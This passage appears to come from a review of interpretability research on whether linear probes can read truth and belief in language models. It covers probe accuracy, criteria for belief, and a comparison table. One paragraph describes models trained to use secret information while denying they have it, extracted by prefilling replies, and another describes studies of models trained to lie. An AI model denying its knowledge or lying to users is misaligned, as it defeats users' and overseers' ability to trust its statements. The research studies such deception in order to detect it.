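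Researchers sometimes infer a model's own belief from a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such cases in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4 percent of the time and a probe's 71.0 percent. However, cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three sets of questions. Usually either the probe or the model had low confidence, and the probe did better partly because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. A probe may also compute an answer that the model never computed. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered correct results from models that gave wrong ones, but couldn't fully rule out that the probes were doing some of the arithmetic.

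Experimenters can also train specific knowledge into a model, which gives them a known answer to check their methods against. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract the secrets was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it, which didn't involve the model's activations.

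Even these labels may be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about. If training has changed what a model represents as true, a lie detector that finds no lie may be correct.

It would help to know what counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

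*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. The purpose of attributing beliefs to a model is to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would not explain it. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, so they can't use it to distinguish what is true from what scientists accept.

*Coherence* means that the readings are logically consistent. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" reads as true, "the dog is to the left of the cup" should too, and its negation should read as false. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't represent it as both even and odd. However, many things besides truth pass this test, as with the searches that use no labels.

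*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the activations works for different topics. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons. A model might track truth differently in every topic, but then researchers couldn't apply what they learned from statements about cities to questions that nobody can answer.

*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Suppose an investor makes good forecasts by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The forecasts draw on information from the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because the uncle acts on his original predictions. To test for use, an experimenter could shift a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was using that representation. The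 test is generally harder to apply because the effect depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that deceives people also does better with an accurate picture of the facts.

Truth directions meet the accuracy and coherence conditions fairly well for simple facts, but they meet the uniformity condition only partly. The evidence that the model uses them comes mainly from experiments in which it has to say whether a statement is true. The evidence of use is stronger for a described character's belief, since removing the router for Anna's belief ruined the model's answers about her but did not affect its answers about reality. For a character, accuracy has to mean agreement with what she would conclude from what she saw. Coherence is a questionable requirement for characters, because a novelist may write one who contradicts himself.

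### Truth and belief compared

No experiment has trained probes for truth and for all three kinds of belief on one model with the same number of labels, so the table combines results from different models. "No study" marks comparisons that researchers do not appear to have made. Zhu and colleagues recovered the facts of a story more accurately than a character's belief about them, but the labels for the facts may have been easier to guess from the wording.

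| Measure | Truth | Described character's belief | Persona's belief | Model's own belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels needed | About 1,400 simple statements gave a reliable direction; people must know the answers | The story supplies them in any number; no study of how few are enough | Somebody must judge what the persona would accept, unless experimenters trained the persona's errors in | No agreed labels; the assistant's usual answers serve as a substitute |
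| Layer | Early to middle for simple facts, later for counting and arithmetic | Usually middle; possibly earlier when the text states the belief | No study comparing layers | No study that separates it from truth |
| Transfer to new topics | Good between simple facts, weaker for claims that take several steps to check | Partial, between two sets of stories and from colours to materials | No study | No study that separates it from truth |
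| Stability across prompts | Poor for many probes; good under persona prompts for one trained on disobedient right answers | Lower when irrelevant text comes before the question | Probes for Bob's errors did not simply follow the output in Alice's texts | No study that separates it from truth |
| Answer key | Yes for settled facts, none beyond human knowledge | Yes, fixed by the story | Exact for trained personas such as Bob, partly guesswork for historical people | None, except perhaps for knowledge that experimenters trained in |
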